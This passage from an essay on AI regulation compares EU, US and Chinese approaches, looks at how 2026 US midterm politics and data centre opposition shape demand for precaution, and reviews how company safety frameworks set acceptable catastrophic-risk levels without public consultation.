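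Public worry cannot have prompted the Act, however, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and the jump in concern that followed. European officials have since lagged behind public opinion in applying the law.

American federal policy comes closer to waiting for proof of harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to stop the states from going further. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.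 EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws. None of the three measures is a statute, and no court had settled the question by the end of November.

States have kept some AI rules and weakened others. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version lacked many important safety and testing requirements. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million each time a company breaks its own published framework.

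Congress may yet decide which level of government regulates AI. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The later version would bar states from placing new obligations on developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed instead making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Since 66% of Americans want more regulation and 12% want less, a federal minimum is much closer to public opinion than a ban on state rules.

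China controls AI early but also promotes it. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This resembles the strong form of precaution, but the company mainly has to show that the chatbot will not produce politically forbidden content. The rules exempt systems that companies build without offering them to the public, and they commit the state to supporting innovation as well as security.

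This matches Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Chinese respondents were keen on state regulation and nearly indifferent between safety and innovation. The match is poor evidence that opinion drives policy in China, because no election obliges the government to follow opinion and the government controls much of what people read about AI. Policy could easily be shaping opinion instead.

### Why worried voters may get little precaution

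Of these three, the United States is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that public demand influences policy. Its public is among the most worried about AI in the world and can vote the government out, but the country has few federal rules on AI.

Most Americans do not vote based on AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in the November midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including immigration and AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), which presents Gallup's ranking from just before the election, lists healthcare and the war with Iran alongside the economy as the top issues.

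In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 66,000 want more AI regulation and 12,000 want less. If 1% of those who want more would change their vote over the issue, a politician who supports regulation gains at most 660 votes. If the industry responds with advertisements, on any subject, that turn 1% of all voters against her, she loses 1,000. She would then get more votes by opposing regulation, even though it has more than five times as many supporters as opponents.

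In 2026, AI companies and investors funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that these groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost. These losses are weaker evidence against the power of industry money than they seem, because Republicans did badly everywhere that year and the candidates with AI money might have lost by more without it. Democrats took both houses of Congress, and *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands.

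The issue also became more important to campaigns. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid messages about holding technology companies to account, and cites some estimates that put the spending at about $60 million, or roughly $440,000 a race. It found only two Democratic advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running these messages, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. Its best argument is that campaigns test messages on voters before paying to air them, so over 130 campaigns must have found that this one worked. But campaigns share consultants and copy one another, so these were not 130 independent tests.

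The content of the advertisements matters more for precaution. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but this was one of several smaller themes. Voters' clearest opinion was also about data centres. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre near them and that 48% of Americans were strongly opposed. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that large majorities of people who had just voted opposed data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks this opposition helped to shape key races.

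A new Congress can therefore claim a mandate to act on electricity bills and on where companies may build. Its mandate to test dangerous models before release is much less clear, although polls show support for that too. Precautions against a catastrophe could get less attention because the public has a simpler complaint about the same companies.

Party loyalty could further weaken demand for regulation. In the autumn 61% of Republicans wanted more AI regulation, but the advertisements that Tech Oversight counted came from Democrats, and Kahan's experiments suggest that people's opinions diverge when they see their own side and its opponents argue for different positions. Republicans may therefore come to regard AI regulation as a Democratic cause. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses, so a law will need Republican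 votes.

Rivalry between countries gives governments a reason to regulate AI slowly even when they share the public's worry. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. If every country delays, the chance may fall a lot. If one country delays and a rival releases a similar system that year, the chance may hardly fall at all, while the delaying country goes without the benefits. Each government can therefore think that a joint delay would be well worthwhile but that delaying alone would achieve nothing. This argument is sound when a rival is close, but politicians also use it when none is.

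Concerns about competition also influenced the EU, though they were more about business than safety. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that people promoted the Omnibus as a way to simplify the rules and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Her view is common among people who work on the law but rare among the German public. In the seven-country survey, well-off and highly educated professionals also had a weaker preference for safety than people with none of these advantages. If the people who write and advise on AI rules come mostly from that group, policy will lean towards innovation even when nobody lobbies for it.

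### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Commission held that setting an acceptable level of risk is a political job. For the most advanced AI, companies have largely set that level themselves. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

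One criterion is whether a company consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, when it decides how much risk to accept. A full score requires a framework to include an organised process for public input and to set out when regulators' input is required. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%, meaning their frameworks did not mention the subject at all. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind scored 10%, but only for drawing on research and on information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public.

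The finding is about documents, and a company may consult people without recording it. Anthropic also released a new version of its framework in February 2026, too late to be included in the review. Even so, SaferAI's scoring gives companies little reason to change, because a company that ignored the public entirely would lose less than one point in 100 (the criterion counts for half of a fifth of 35% of a quarter of the overall score).

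There is also currently no clear level of risk to ask the public about. None of the companies defines its limit by both probability and severity. For misuse, xAI sets the severity at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it is unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. The same event could exceed xAI's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's.

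The reviewed versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also allowed the companies to judge their safeguards partly by what other developers do. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, its own addition to the risk would be small. This is the same argument made about rival states, and it makes the least careful developer's choice matter more than the public's. Californian law does not correct this, because it punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks but lets them set the level of risk. The EU's code of practice for advanced models goes further by requiring companies that sign it to submit frameworks that meet set criteria.

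Governments have consulted the public about numerical risk limits before. After a long inquiry into a planned nuclear power station at Sizewell in England, the inspector asked the Health and Safety Executive to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. Its 1988 document proposed that no large industrial plant should expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. The regulator invited comments and published a revised edition in 1992. An AI regulator could start from a limit like the example Stelling and colleagues give, a less than 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in economic damage, and ask people whether that limit is too high.
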